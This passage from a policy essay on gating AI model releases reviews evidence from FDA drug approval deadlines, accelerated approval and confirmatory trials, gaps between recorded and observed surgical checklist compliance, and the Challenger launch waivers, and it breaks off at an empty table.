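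European patients did get some devices much sooner. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) found a gap of three to seven years between European and American approval for ten heart and vascular treatments. Of the 27 European-approved devices in their study, only seven had FDA approval. Some of the delayed or unapproved devices would presumably have helped American patients, so holding them back was a false alarm by the strict gate.

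But a device helps patients only once doctors use it. In TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, Hwang cited other researchers' data suggesting that European doctors often wait for results from American trials before recommending a device. If so, earlier approval helped patients less than the gap in approval dates suggests. The European system may also have relied on evidence that the FDA's gate forced manufacturers to produce, so its record might have been worse if the FDA had been equally lenient.

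The stricter gate was also sometimes faster. OrthoBuzz (2016), a blog for orthopaedic surgeons, pointed out that the FDA approved the orthopaedic devices in Hwang and colleagues' study faster than Europe did. How long a gate delays a product depends on the checker's staff and procedures as well as the standard it applies.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Several AI proposals would give a government reviewer a fixed time to finish, and the FDA has worked with deadlines since 1992. Before then, it had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Under a deal with Congress and the drug industry, companies began paying fees for reviews, and the FDA promised to decide most applications on time. The target was 12 months for a standard drug, later cut to 10, and 6 months for a high-priority drug.

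KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the drop wasn't due to the deadlines alone.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review, if it had not already done so. The table gives their estimates for standard drugs relative to a common baseline, so a higher number means approval was more likely in that month.

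| Month of review | Before deadlines | 12-month deadline | 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline. High-priority drugs show the same pattern, with approval eight times as likely in month 6, when the review was due, as in month 4.

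The dispute is about whether the approvals just before the deadline were worse. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues reported in March 2008 that they were, and the FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. By July Carpenter had published a correction, which KFF Health News summarised in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. A "severe safety problem" here means that the drug left the market or received a black-box warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label.

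| Version | Problems among drugs approved near the deadline | Problems among other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008 | 15% | 5% |

The corrected figures cover 88 drugs near the deadline, of which about 13 had problems, and 226 others, of which about 11 did. At the second group's rate, the first would have had about four. The finding therefore depends on roughly nine drugs, so even a few errors in the data matter. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" in its own records.

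The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which approvals were close to the deadline. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, 88 of 314 drugs (28%) were in this group.

The 2012 study used a larger sample and more measures. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts.

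One alternative explanation is that difficult drugs reach the deadline more often because they take longer to review, and that they would have caused more problems anyway. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. They also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs that took about as long to review before deadlines existed, and still found a difference.

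Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, said that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected both, the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, the agency under criticism, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. The deadlines' effect on the timing of FDA drug approvals is well established, but whether they made the agency's decisions less safe is still disputed.

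If they did, Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage came at the end of the review, when the agency and the company work out warnings and plans for managing risks. A hurried reviewer might correctly approve a drug but put too weak a warning on its label. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI model might correctly allow its release but have no time to settle the conditions, such as which users should get the model's most dangerous capabilities.

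The FDA's incentives also favoured speed. A missed deadline is obvious immediately, while a bad approval may not be discovered for years, and the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many deadlines. This pressure works against the caution that Malladi's model predicts in a regulator that outsiders will judge in hindsight.

When the FDA missed a deadline, the drug stayed off the market until the review was finished, and the agency approved many drugs late. Some AI proposals would remove that option. Under the American AI Security Act, a model could be released once the deadline passed, so a reviewer with doubts on the last day would have to turn them into recommendations at once or lose the chance to impose any. That could lead to hasty objections to safe models as well as missed dangers. Which would be more common can't be judged from the FDA's record, because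 a missed deadline never allowed a drug onto the market.

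## Follow-up studies of conditional release

A regulator with doubts about a product can let the company sell it on the condition that the company finishes the research afterwards. People get a useful product sooner, but they are protected from a bad one only if the company does the research and someone acts on the result. The best-documented cases involve cancer drugs in the United States.

### Approval on a stand-in measure

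The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, for drugs that treat serious diseases. The most convincing evidence for a cancer drug is that patients live longer or feel better, but this can take years to establish. Under accelerated approval, a company can instead show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in measure that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

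Accelerated approval is a hard gate, but part of the test comes after approval, when the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. According to the FDA's *Project Confirm*, the agency and the company agree at approval on dates for completing the trial and submitting the final report. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it doesn't, the company can withdraw the drug for that use, or the FDA can do so after a public hearing.

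A follow-up study can reverse the result that justified a conditional release. In December 2014 the FDA approved olaparib for a type of ovarian cancer because tumours had shrunk in a trial of 137 patients with no comparison group. A later trial randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy, and survival was worse with olaparib. The manufacturer withdrew the drug for this use. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, which describes the case, notes that a drug can shrink tumours and still fail to extend life if its side effects kill patients or interrupt their treatment.

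### What the confirmatory trials found

Researchers have followed three overlapping groups of cancer approvals. The FDA approves a drug for one use at a time, so the same drug can appear more than once.

| Approvals granted | Number | Duty met, in the FDA's judgement | Withdrawn | Still pending | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to May 2017 | 93 | About 51 | 5 | About 37 | 19 lengthened life |
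| 2013 to 2017 | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 20 lengthened or improved life |
| 1992 to 2022 | 166 | 102 | 30 | 34 | 34 of the 102 lengthened life |

The benefits in the first row come from a review by Bishal Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Aaron Kesselheim, which Maestro Database's *Assessment of the clinical benefit of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2019) summarises. Besides the 19 drugs that lengthened life, 20 improved a different surrogate endpoint and 19 improved the same one used for their approval. A trial that measures the same surrogate again leaves the original doubt about the drug's clinical benefit unresolved. The FDA's review of these 93 approvals, which *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* cites, found that companies had met their duties for 55%.

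Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff studied the second group, which had at least five years of follow-up. The FDA converted 29 of the 46 approvals, but only 20 of the drugs had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life, so at least nine conversions lacked evidence of either benefit. The seven pending trials had been running for a median of 6.3 years after approval, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. The figure of 20 may be too high, because Liu and his coauthors had to use other published data for those seven.

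*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers outcomes for the largest group up to August 2024. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

A drug without a proven survival benefit may still help. In slow-growing cancers, later treatments can hide a drug's effect on survival, and Cliff recommends collecting good data on quality of life in these cases. But the table shows that a status of "duty met" is a poor guide to whether anyone has answered the question the FDA left open at approval.

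### Late trials and movable dates

*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) checked whether companies met the agreed deadlines. Of 100 required trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Companies had eventually fulfilled 27 of these, typically a year after the deadline, but 24 were still unfinished and typically 1.8 years overdue. Cancer trials were late less often (39 of 84) than other trials (15 of 16).

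A trial can also count as on time because someone has moved its deadline. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* examined 30 approvals that had been pending for more than 3.2 years. It classed 22 as on time, 12 of them only by revised dates. Some original deadlines were also generous, and the FDA gave the maker of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, nine years to finish its confirmatory trial.

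Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counted 110 accelerated approvals across all diseases that were still awaiting confirmation at the end of 2024. The FDA had granted 87 of them in the previous five years. The group advocates for the program, but the fact that so many of the approvals are recent is a fair reason not to treat every open trial as neglected.

Approval makes the remaining trial harder to finish. Patients can get the drug from their doctor, so fewer will join a trial that might assign them to something else. The company is also already earning money from the drug. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* describes a study of 29 cancer uses in which prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and by only 1 point after conversion to regular approval. A company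 that already has most of its sales has little to gain from finishing the trial and may lose the product if the result is bad.

The article also reports that companies were more likely to finish follow-up studies on time when the FDA accepted weaker endpoints. A regulator could therefore improve its compliance figures by lowering its requirements, without anyone learning more about the drugs.

### After a trial fails

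In *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (2021), Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim found 18 cancer approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed or never been completed. By July 2021, the manufacturers had withdrawn 11, and the FDA had revoked one, bevacizumab for breast cancer, over its manufacturer's objection. The other six remained on the label. Manufacturers typically withdrew a use 1.6 years after the bad result was announced.

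Some delay is defensible because a failed trial doesn't prove a drug is useless. The FDA kept nivolumab on the market for melanoma after the required trial failed, because other trials had succeeded. In April 2021, the agency's advisers considered six approvals with failed trials and voted to keep four while companies completed further trials. They voted against keeping the other two, and the manufacturers withdrew both in July.

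Six of the 11 voluntary withdrawals were in 2021, as the FDA increased pressure on companies. Companies also lost relatively little by withdrawing, because almost all of these drugs stayed on the market for other uses. An AI developer that withdrew its main model would lose much more, but it could similarly withdraw one capability or one group's access.

Doctors can stop prescribing a drug before its approval is formally withdrawn. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines*, a news article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes research on four withdrawn approvals. Prescribing fell after the failed trials, sometimes long before the label changed. However, Gyawali and his coauthors found that treatment guidelines still strongly endorsed several drugs after their trials had failed. Publishing a bad result can therefore reduce harm without a ban, but the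 effect is uneven.

### What early access gave patients

The FDA says that accelerated approval has brought cancer patients life-saving drugs a median of 3.1 years earlier. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated what earlier access was worth to people on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. They compared early access with waiting for the confirmatory trial for 90 drug uses that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020.

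About 179,000 patients received a drug early and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months each. The gain was very uneven, with three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer producing 68% of it. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that the manufacturer or the FDA later withdrew. The extra cost to Medicare was about $20 billion. These figures come from a model that combines trial results with estimated patient numbers, so they are less certain than a count of deaths would be.

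A rule that made every company wait for its confirmatory trial would have lost most of this benefit by delaying three drugs. A stricter first test might have let those three through and held back weaker drugs, but existing measures were not precise enough to do this well. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025) scored the evidence available at approval on a European scale of clinical benefit. Low-scoring drugs had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal. Combined with the group's study of conversions, these results show that blocking every low-scoring drug would have stopped 24 of the 29 scored drugs that companies or the FDA later withdrew, but also 62 of the 101 that the FDA later converted to regular approval.

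Some risks also become apparent only after a product is in use. Accelerated approval brought drugs for diseases other than cancer to patients about 4.5 years earlier, and the FDA often added black-box warnings later, when doctors and researchers discovered new serious risks. A longer trial might have found some of these risks, but a rare side effect may not show up until many thousands of people have taken a drug. This is the strongest argument for leaving some duties until after release, and it also applies to AI misuse that no tester has thought of.

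### Starting the trial before approval

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must also report their progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the trial fails to confirm its benefit. The first power lets the FDA make part of the postponed duty a condition of approval. A company may have to show that the trial is under way, though it still doesn't need the result.

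The FDA has defined "under way" so that a company can't satisfy the rule with a plan alone. According to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, the agency generally expects the company to have begun enrolling patients, set a realistic completion date and shown that it can finish on time. Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, went further than the law requires. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that he said he would refuse accelerated approval without a trial under way, even if the drug appeared safe and effective.

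The idea has support from earlier approvals. Tibau and colleagues compared cancer drugs whose confirmatory trial was running at approval with those whose trial had not begun:

| Outcome | Trial already running | Trial not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to conversion | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Median time to withdrawal | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

An early start was therefore associated with quicker answers, whether good or bad. Part of the gap arises because time is measured from approval, and some trials were already under way by then. Trials of all kinds that began after approval started a median of 18.5 months after it. Better-organised companies may also start trials sooner and finish them faster. Drugs with an early trial were also converted more often, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Tibau and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

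These figures don't include the effect of delay. If a company has to enroll patients before it applies, fewer people take an unproven drug, but everyone waits longer for one that works. The delay should be short when the company plans both trials together, and longer for a small company that needs revenue from the first approval to pay for the second trial.

The FDA has used the new powers. In February 2024 it used the faster procedure to remove a drug for multiple myeloma, MDedge reports. In March it refused two applications for odronextamab, a blood cancer drug, because the confirmatory trials had not progressed far enough, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*.

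It is less clear whether the reform has changed companies' behaviour. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect* found that 10 of the 11 new drugs and vaccines with accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way or complete. But about 75% of the earlier cancer approvals with a known outcome already had one. At that rate, 10 or more of 11 products would have a trial about one time in five. It is also too soon to judge how quickly the trials finish, because conversion usually takes about three years.

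Companies may also be able to avoid the new condition. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of two decades of adult cancer approvals, most of which were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. If the FDA grants regular approval on similar evidence, the company doesn't have to run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval would have required.

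### Conditions that are kept

The best evidence supports starting the work before release, although nobody assigned early starts at random. Dated milestones have a weaker record, because more than half of the required trials missed their dates and the FDA could revise them. Milestones probably work better when missing one has an automatic consequence.

The European Union builds such a consequence into its conditional marketing authorisation, which also lets a company sell a medicine before the evidence is complete. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it. If nobody acts, it lapses, whereas American accelerated approval stays in force. The difference resembles the one between a hold point and a witness point. The American studies can't show how much expiry helps, and a regulator that renewed every authorisation as a formality would lose the advantage.

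A release that expires would suit the hypothetical developer with 60 attempts still to run on Tuesday, because the testing is already under way. The developer could give a limited group access to the model on its own servers, and that access would end on Thursday night unless the outside team signed off. One of those users could still carry out a serious attack before then, so the arrangement suits faults that can do only limited damage in two days.

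The deadlines would have to be much shorter than those for drugs. A developer that replaces its model every few months could miss a three-year deadline and lose little, because few customers would still be using the old model. Expiry and withdrawal also work only while the developer alone hosts the model, so before it publishes the weights, it has to meet any condition whose failure might lead to withdrawal.

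## Studies that set reported against observed compliance

A condition on a release protects people only if someone meets it, and regulators usually rely on a record to learn whether someone did. The false pollution audits in Gujarat showed how wrong a record can be when the audited company pays for it. Surgical checklists allow a closer look at the difference between recorded and actual compliance, because hospitals in many countries use much the same list, staff record whether they used it, and researchers have watched staff using it.

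### The first results

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The original has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points. At sign-in, before the anaesthetic, the team confirms the patient's identity and asks about risks such as allergies. At time-out, before the first cut, team members introduce themselves and confirm the patient, the site and the procedure. At sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, the team confirms the instrument count and discusses recovery.

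Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared outcomes before and after eight hospitals adopted the surgical safety checklist, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Amman. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to the summary in Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025), *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service started a national program within weeks of the study's publication.

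The study had no comparison group, so anything else that improved in those hospitals at the same time would have made the checklist look more effective. Hospital staff also knew that researchers were studying them.

### Near-complete compliance in Ontario

Ontario provided a much larger test when its health ministry required hospitals, from July 2010, to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 procedures before the checklist with 106,000 after it, at 101 hospitals. The "before" period ended three months before each hospital introduced the checklist, and the "after" period began three months after.

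| Outcome, adjusted for differences between patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Surgical complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Emergency visit within 30 days of discharge | 10.44% | 10.55% |
| Readmission within 30 days of discharge | 3.11% | 3.14% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, though reported compliance was almost perfect. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. More than a third of the hospitals in the study introduced it in April 2010, so their second period began in July, when the reported figure reached 98%.

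The checklist may still have helped. About 64 fewer patients died in the second period than would have died at the earlier rate, though that fall may have been due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range excludes the fall of nearly half found at the eight hospitals.

### What observers counted

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compares a hospital's records with recordings of the same 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen, which is one way to find out what a 98% figure means. A system in the operating room captured video and sound while a nurse ticked off the checklist items in the patient's electronic record as usual. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items.

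| Part of the checklist | Items completed, on video | Items completed, in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 40% | 80% |
| Time-out | 47% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 57% | 92% |
| Whole list | 47% | 89% |

In a typical operation, then, the team went through about 13 items and the record listed about 25. Yet both sources showed a sign-in and a time-out every time. A hospital that reported only whether its teams had used the checklist at those two points could have truthfully claimed 100% compliance.

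The two sources disagreed about whether sign-out happened at all in some operations. The researchers saw no sign-out on video in nine operations, but only about three of the records lacked one, so at least six records described a sign-out that the researchers couldn't find.

Part of the gap comes from the strict definition of completion on video, which required someone to say the item aloud at the right time. A nurse silently reading the patient's list of allergies would not count. In 14 of the 45 operations, the nurses left much of the sign-in blank, mainly the items that concerned the anaesthetists. In the other 31 they ticked almost every box, and hardly any records fell in between. That pattern looks more like ticking boxes in blocks than recording each item as the team dealt with it.

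Measured compliance can depend heavily on how compliance is defined. *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* (Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues, 2022) reports 715 usable observations from a Swiss program that trained staff at 11 hospitals to observe their colleagues. Teams applied the checklist in 98% of the observations. On average, someone read out 86% of the standard items, a second person confirmed 76% aloud, and someone checked 41% against another source. Any of these four percentages could appear in a report as "compliance". At time-out, for example, teams read out the patient's identity 97% of the time, but only 45% of the time did they compare it with a source such as the patient's wristband, which is the check most likely to reveal that they have the wrong patient.

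Observers can also change the behavior they measure. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019) had two trained observers watch 72 time-outs and 32 sign-outs in Basel. Apart from the surgeon's opening request, teams completed each time-out item in at least 96% of cases, about twice the average rate in Copenhagen. Basel's teams may have been better, but they openly acknowledged the observers in 21% of the situations, and people may read a list more carefully when they know someone is watching.

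Teams in Basel performed sign-out correctly only 7 times out of 32, even while being observed. Usually a surgeon or nurse had already left the room, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere. An observer can make people more attentive but doesn't make absent or busy staff available. The study gives no reported rate for the same operations, so it shows where teams omitted steps but not whether the hospital recorded those steps as done.

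Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual checklist items at an American children's hospital and attributed this to how the hospital had introduced the checklist. In Colorado, hospitals reported that using a checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey found that use was inconsistent. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then collected 854 direct observations from ten hospitals and also found incomplete compliance.

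### Why staff tick the box

Interviews can help explain why a record is wrong, which a video can't show. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports on 2011 interviews with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them from Ontario. Most said teams went through the checklist inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon said nurses lean toward marking it complete because "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead".

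Interviews can't show how common this was. Only 22 of the 607 physicians the researchers invited took part, and those with a complaint may have been more willing to talk. But several participants described the same false entry, which is good evidence that it happened in more than one hospital.

For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario between 2017 and 2019, and saw nurses make false entries on the checklist. Nurses often ticked all the boxes before the operation, sometimes while colleagues were still putting the patient to sleep. The nurses agreed that teams never held the debriefing at the end, yet the box for it was always ticked.

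The nurses had practical reasons for ticking boxes early. If a box was blank, the hospital's system sent an error notice, sometimes weeks later, to the nurse who had finished the chart. That nurse might not have been in the room at the relevant moment, and asking the surgeon could lead to an unpleasant exchange. The hospital also aimed to complete 100% of charts, and the ministry considered the hospital's checklist figure when deciding funding. Nobody audited the figure at the time.

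Unlike the Gujarat auditors, no one in this account gained much from a false entry. The nurse had to vouch for something the surgeon controlled, and answering "no" honestly caused trouble for the nurse rather than the surgeon. A junior employee at an AI developer who has to certify that another team finished its safety tests could be in the same position.

Pressure from managers can improve paperwork without anyone knowing whether practice has improved too. Krstulović and colleagues reviewed 1,437 completed surgical checklists at a hospital in Split, Croatia, while the hospital pressed staff to fill them in. The director sent a letter, then officials met the heads of department, and finally an internal audit examined the forms. Average completeness rose from 78% to 95%. The section for staff names and signatures, which one person could complete, improved fastest, from 71% to 100% after the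 letter alone. Sign-out, which requires the whole team, reached only 88%. The researchers examined only the forms, so the gain may reflect better surgical practice, better form-filling, or both.

### Three explanations for Ontario

The first explanation for Ontario's disappointing result is that teams didn't really use the checklist. The Hospitalist suggested this in a 2014 headline, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed only 39% of checklists after the checklist became mandatory. The odds of death there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. But teams may skip steps in the most urgent cases, where patients are more likely to die anyway, and Urbach and colleagues think such selection explains much of the pattern.

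Some rough arithmetic shows how poor the use would have to be. Suppose that full use cuts deaths by 47%, as in the eight hospitals, that partial use does nothing, and that nothing else changed. If Ontario's teams used the list fully in a share s of operations, deaths would fall by about

47% × s.

The best estimate from Ontario is a 9% fall in the odds of death, which gives an s of about 19%. The largest fall consistent with the data is 20%, which gives an s of about 43%. The two studies are therefore compatible if Ontario's teams used the list fully in fewer than about 43% of operations while their hospitals reported 98%. The Dutch figure of 39% is just below that limit. The Copenhagen recordings make such a large gap between reported and actual use plausible, but nobody filmed Ontario's operations in 2010 to check for one.

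A second possibility is that three to six months was too soon for an effect. Gagliardi and colleagues point out that most studies measured adherence or outcomes within three months of introducing a checklist, when staff may not yet have adopted it. This is the weakest of the three explanations, because Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter intervals, and nurses at Facey and colleagues' hospital were still ticking boxes in advance at least seven years after Ontario's reporting requirement began.

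The third explanation is that the checklist never had such a large effect. The staff in the eight hospitals may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Most of the other studies with large effects combined the checklist with team training or a broader safety system, so the checklist may not have caused all of the improvement. Hospitals also tend to publish their successes. Among 101 hospitals in Ontario, complications fell significantly at six and rose significantly at three. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes, but any of the six could have published its own result as proof that the checklist works.

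Poor use and an exaggerated first estimate probably both played a part. To separate them, we would need to know how often teams used the checklist properly. Ontario collected compliance figures from every hospital, but they were always close to 100%, so they can't distinguish the hospitals that used the checklist from those that only ticked the boxes.

### Benefit where adherence was high

*Evidence-Based Checklist to Delay Cardiac Arrest in Brain-Dead Potential Organ Donors* (Westphal, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of DONORS, a trial in Brazil that recorded adherence for each patient. The patients were brain-dead, and their organs could save others if their hearts kept beating until surgeons could remove the organs. The trial randomly assigned which of 63 hospitals received a bedside checklist with 13 goals, such as keeping blood pressure within a range, and 14 actions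 for reaching them. Staff went through the checklist every six hours.

Hospitals with the checklist lost 9.4% of 743 potential donors to cardiac arrest, compared with 14.8% of 792 in the other hospitals. The difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between patients in the same hospital. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference of this size, because its designers had expected a fall of ten percentage points from a much higher starting rate.

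The researchers then divided the checklist patients into five groups, according to how many of the recommended actions staff had followed.

| Recommended actions followed | Potential donors lost to cardiac arrest |
|---|---|
| Up to 57% | 14% |
| 57% to 73% | 13% |
| 73% to 84% | 9.6% |
| 84% to 93% | 6.4% |
| More than 93% | 2.6% |

The study randomized which hospitals received the checklist, but not how closely they followed it. The hospitals that followed it best also had a higher proportion of intensive-care beds and more experience with potential donors, and either could have kept more hearts beating without a checklist. The results therefore don't show that a gate enforcing all the actions would have brought losses down to 2.6% everywhere.

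The scoring may have added to the pattern. Staff got credit for an action if they performed it or if the patient didn't need it, so they would have scored well almost automatically with a stable patient who needed little. Stable patients are also less likely to have a cardiac arrest. Westphal and colleagues found that patients with high and low adherence had similar recorded characteristics, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they warn that the comparison is still open to confounding. Although the trial's organisers monitored the data, the staff who gave the care also recorded it, so even this measure of adherence was partly self-reported.

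To learn whether better adherence saves donors, researchers would have to randomise something that raises adherence. They could give every hospital the checklist and, in a random half, add software that blocks each step until staff have dealt with the one before. This would directly compare a gate with a request, which DONORS wasn't designed to do.

### What each method can detect

The table ranks methods of measuring adherence by how close they come to practice, starting with the most distant.

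| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own percentage | Failures that the organisation admits | Skipped items and false ticks |
| Review of completed forms | Blank entries | False ticks |
| Confidential interviews | False ticks, and the reasons for them | How often they happen |
| Visible observers | Skipped items and absent or distracted staff | What staff do when nobody is watching |
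| Unannounced observers | The same, with less chance for staff to prepare | Most cases, because observers see only a few |
| Audio recording | What people said, and when | Silent checks, and who was paying attention |
| Video with sound | What people said and did, with a chance to look again | Whether the team would have caught a mistake |
| Planted error | Whether the team catches that mistake | Other kinds of mistake |

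A surgeon might plant an error by deliberately reading out the wrong side of the body and waiting for someone to object. This is the only method in the table that directly tests whether the checklist catches errors, because a team can read every item aloud without listening.

The order is only a rough guide, because observers differ. Fridrich and colleagues note that outside auditors are more objective but usually announce their visits, while coworkers are accepted more easily but tend to score generously. Recordings also need an agreed scoring method. Salgado, Barber and Danic had to develop a new scoring system for their audio recordings of checklists.

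The methods near the bottom of the table also cost more per case, so it makes sense to combine them with cheaper ones. *Improving Compliance with a Rounding Checklist through Low- and High-technology Interventions* (Carr, Padula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a combination in a newborn intensive-care unit in Philadelphia. Unannounced observers had recorded fewer than five cases a day. An electronic checklist raised the number to 96, and for about five months the researchers checked its entries against the observers' records. When the pandemic kept observers away, only the electronic entries remained. By then the average time to complete the list had fallen from 46 seconds to 11. The new tool filled in some answers automatically, which may explain the speed, but without observers it is hard to rule out that staff were also giving the questions less thought.

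AI testing has an advantage here because software can log each attempt as it happens. In the invented case from the start, a log would show that the outside team had made 140 of its 200 attempts, whatever was written in the system card. Such a log is closer to a video than to a ticked box, though it doesn't show whether the attempts were any good. Scores that outsiders give developers from published documents are closer to a review of completed forms.

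A hard gate can have the same gap between reported and observed compliance if ticking a box opens it. At the Ontario teaching hospital, the electronic form was meant to make sure that nobody forgot the checklist. One nurse told Facey and colleagues that staff had to enter "yes" even when the team had skipped part of it, "or the chart cannot be completed". Nurses could enter "no", but most didn't see it as a realistic choice. The software made staff fill in the form without ensuring that they completed the checklist. Similarly, release software that waits for someone to enter "testing complete" would stop a developer that had forgotten the test, but not one that skipped it to save time and made the entry anyway. The software would be harder to bypass if it counted the attempts in the log itself and blocked the release at 140.

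## Inquiries into gates that were waived, delegated or gamed

The Ontario nurses who entered "yes" for a skipped step bypassed a gate that everyone else thought was still working. Accident inquiries can show how the same thing happens over several years, because investigators can make people testify and hand over documents. NASA had a rule against launching the space shuttle with an unsolved critical problem, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX before it could carry passengers. Neither gate prevented a disaster. Inquiries are the best evidence of how gates fail, but they can't show how often, because they usually follow failures.

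### A launch constraint on the space shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test, when engineers found that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing, which could leave the secondary ring without contact. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, stopped counting the secondary ring as a full backup. Shuttle rules required most systems to survive a failure, so the boosters now needed a waiver. A NASA official signed one on March 28, 1983, and the next shuttle flew on April 4. Two colleagues told investigators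 that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied.

A worse failure came in April 1985, in the joint between a booster and its nozzle. Engineers who took the booster apart found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches of rubber. The maximum in their model was 0.090. Gas had also eroded the secondary ring, which had never happened before. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, a serious open problem constrained launch until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight.

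Mulloy then waived the constraint for Challenger's final flight and each of the six flights before it. The commission recorded what happened to the seals on those six earlier flights. Field joints connect the booster segments.

| Flight | Launched | Nozzle joints | Field joints |
|---|---|---|---|
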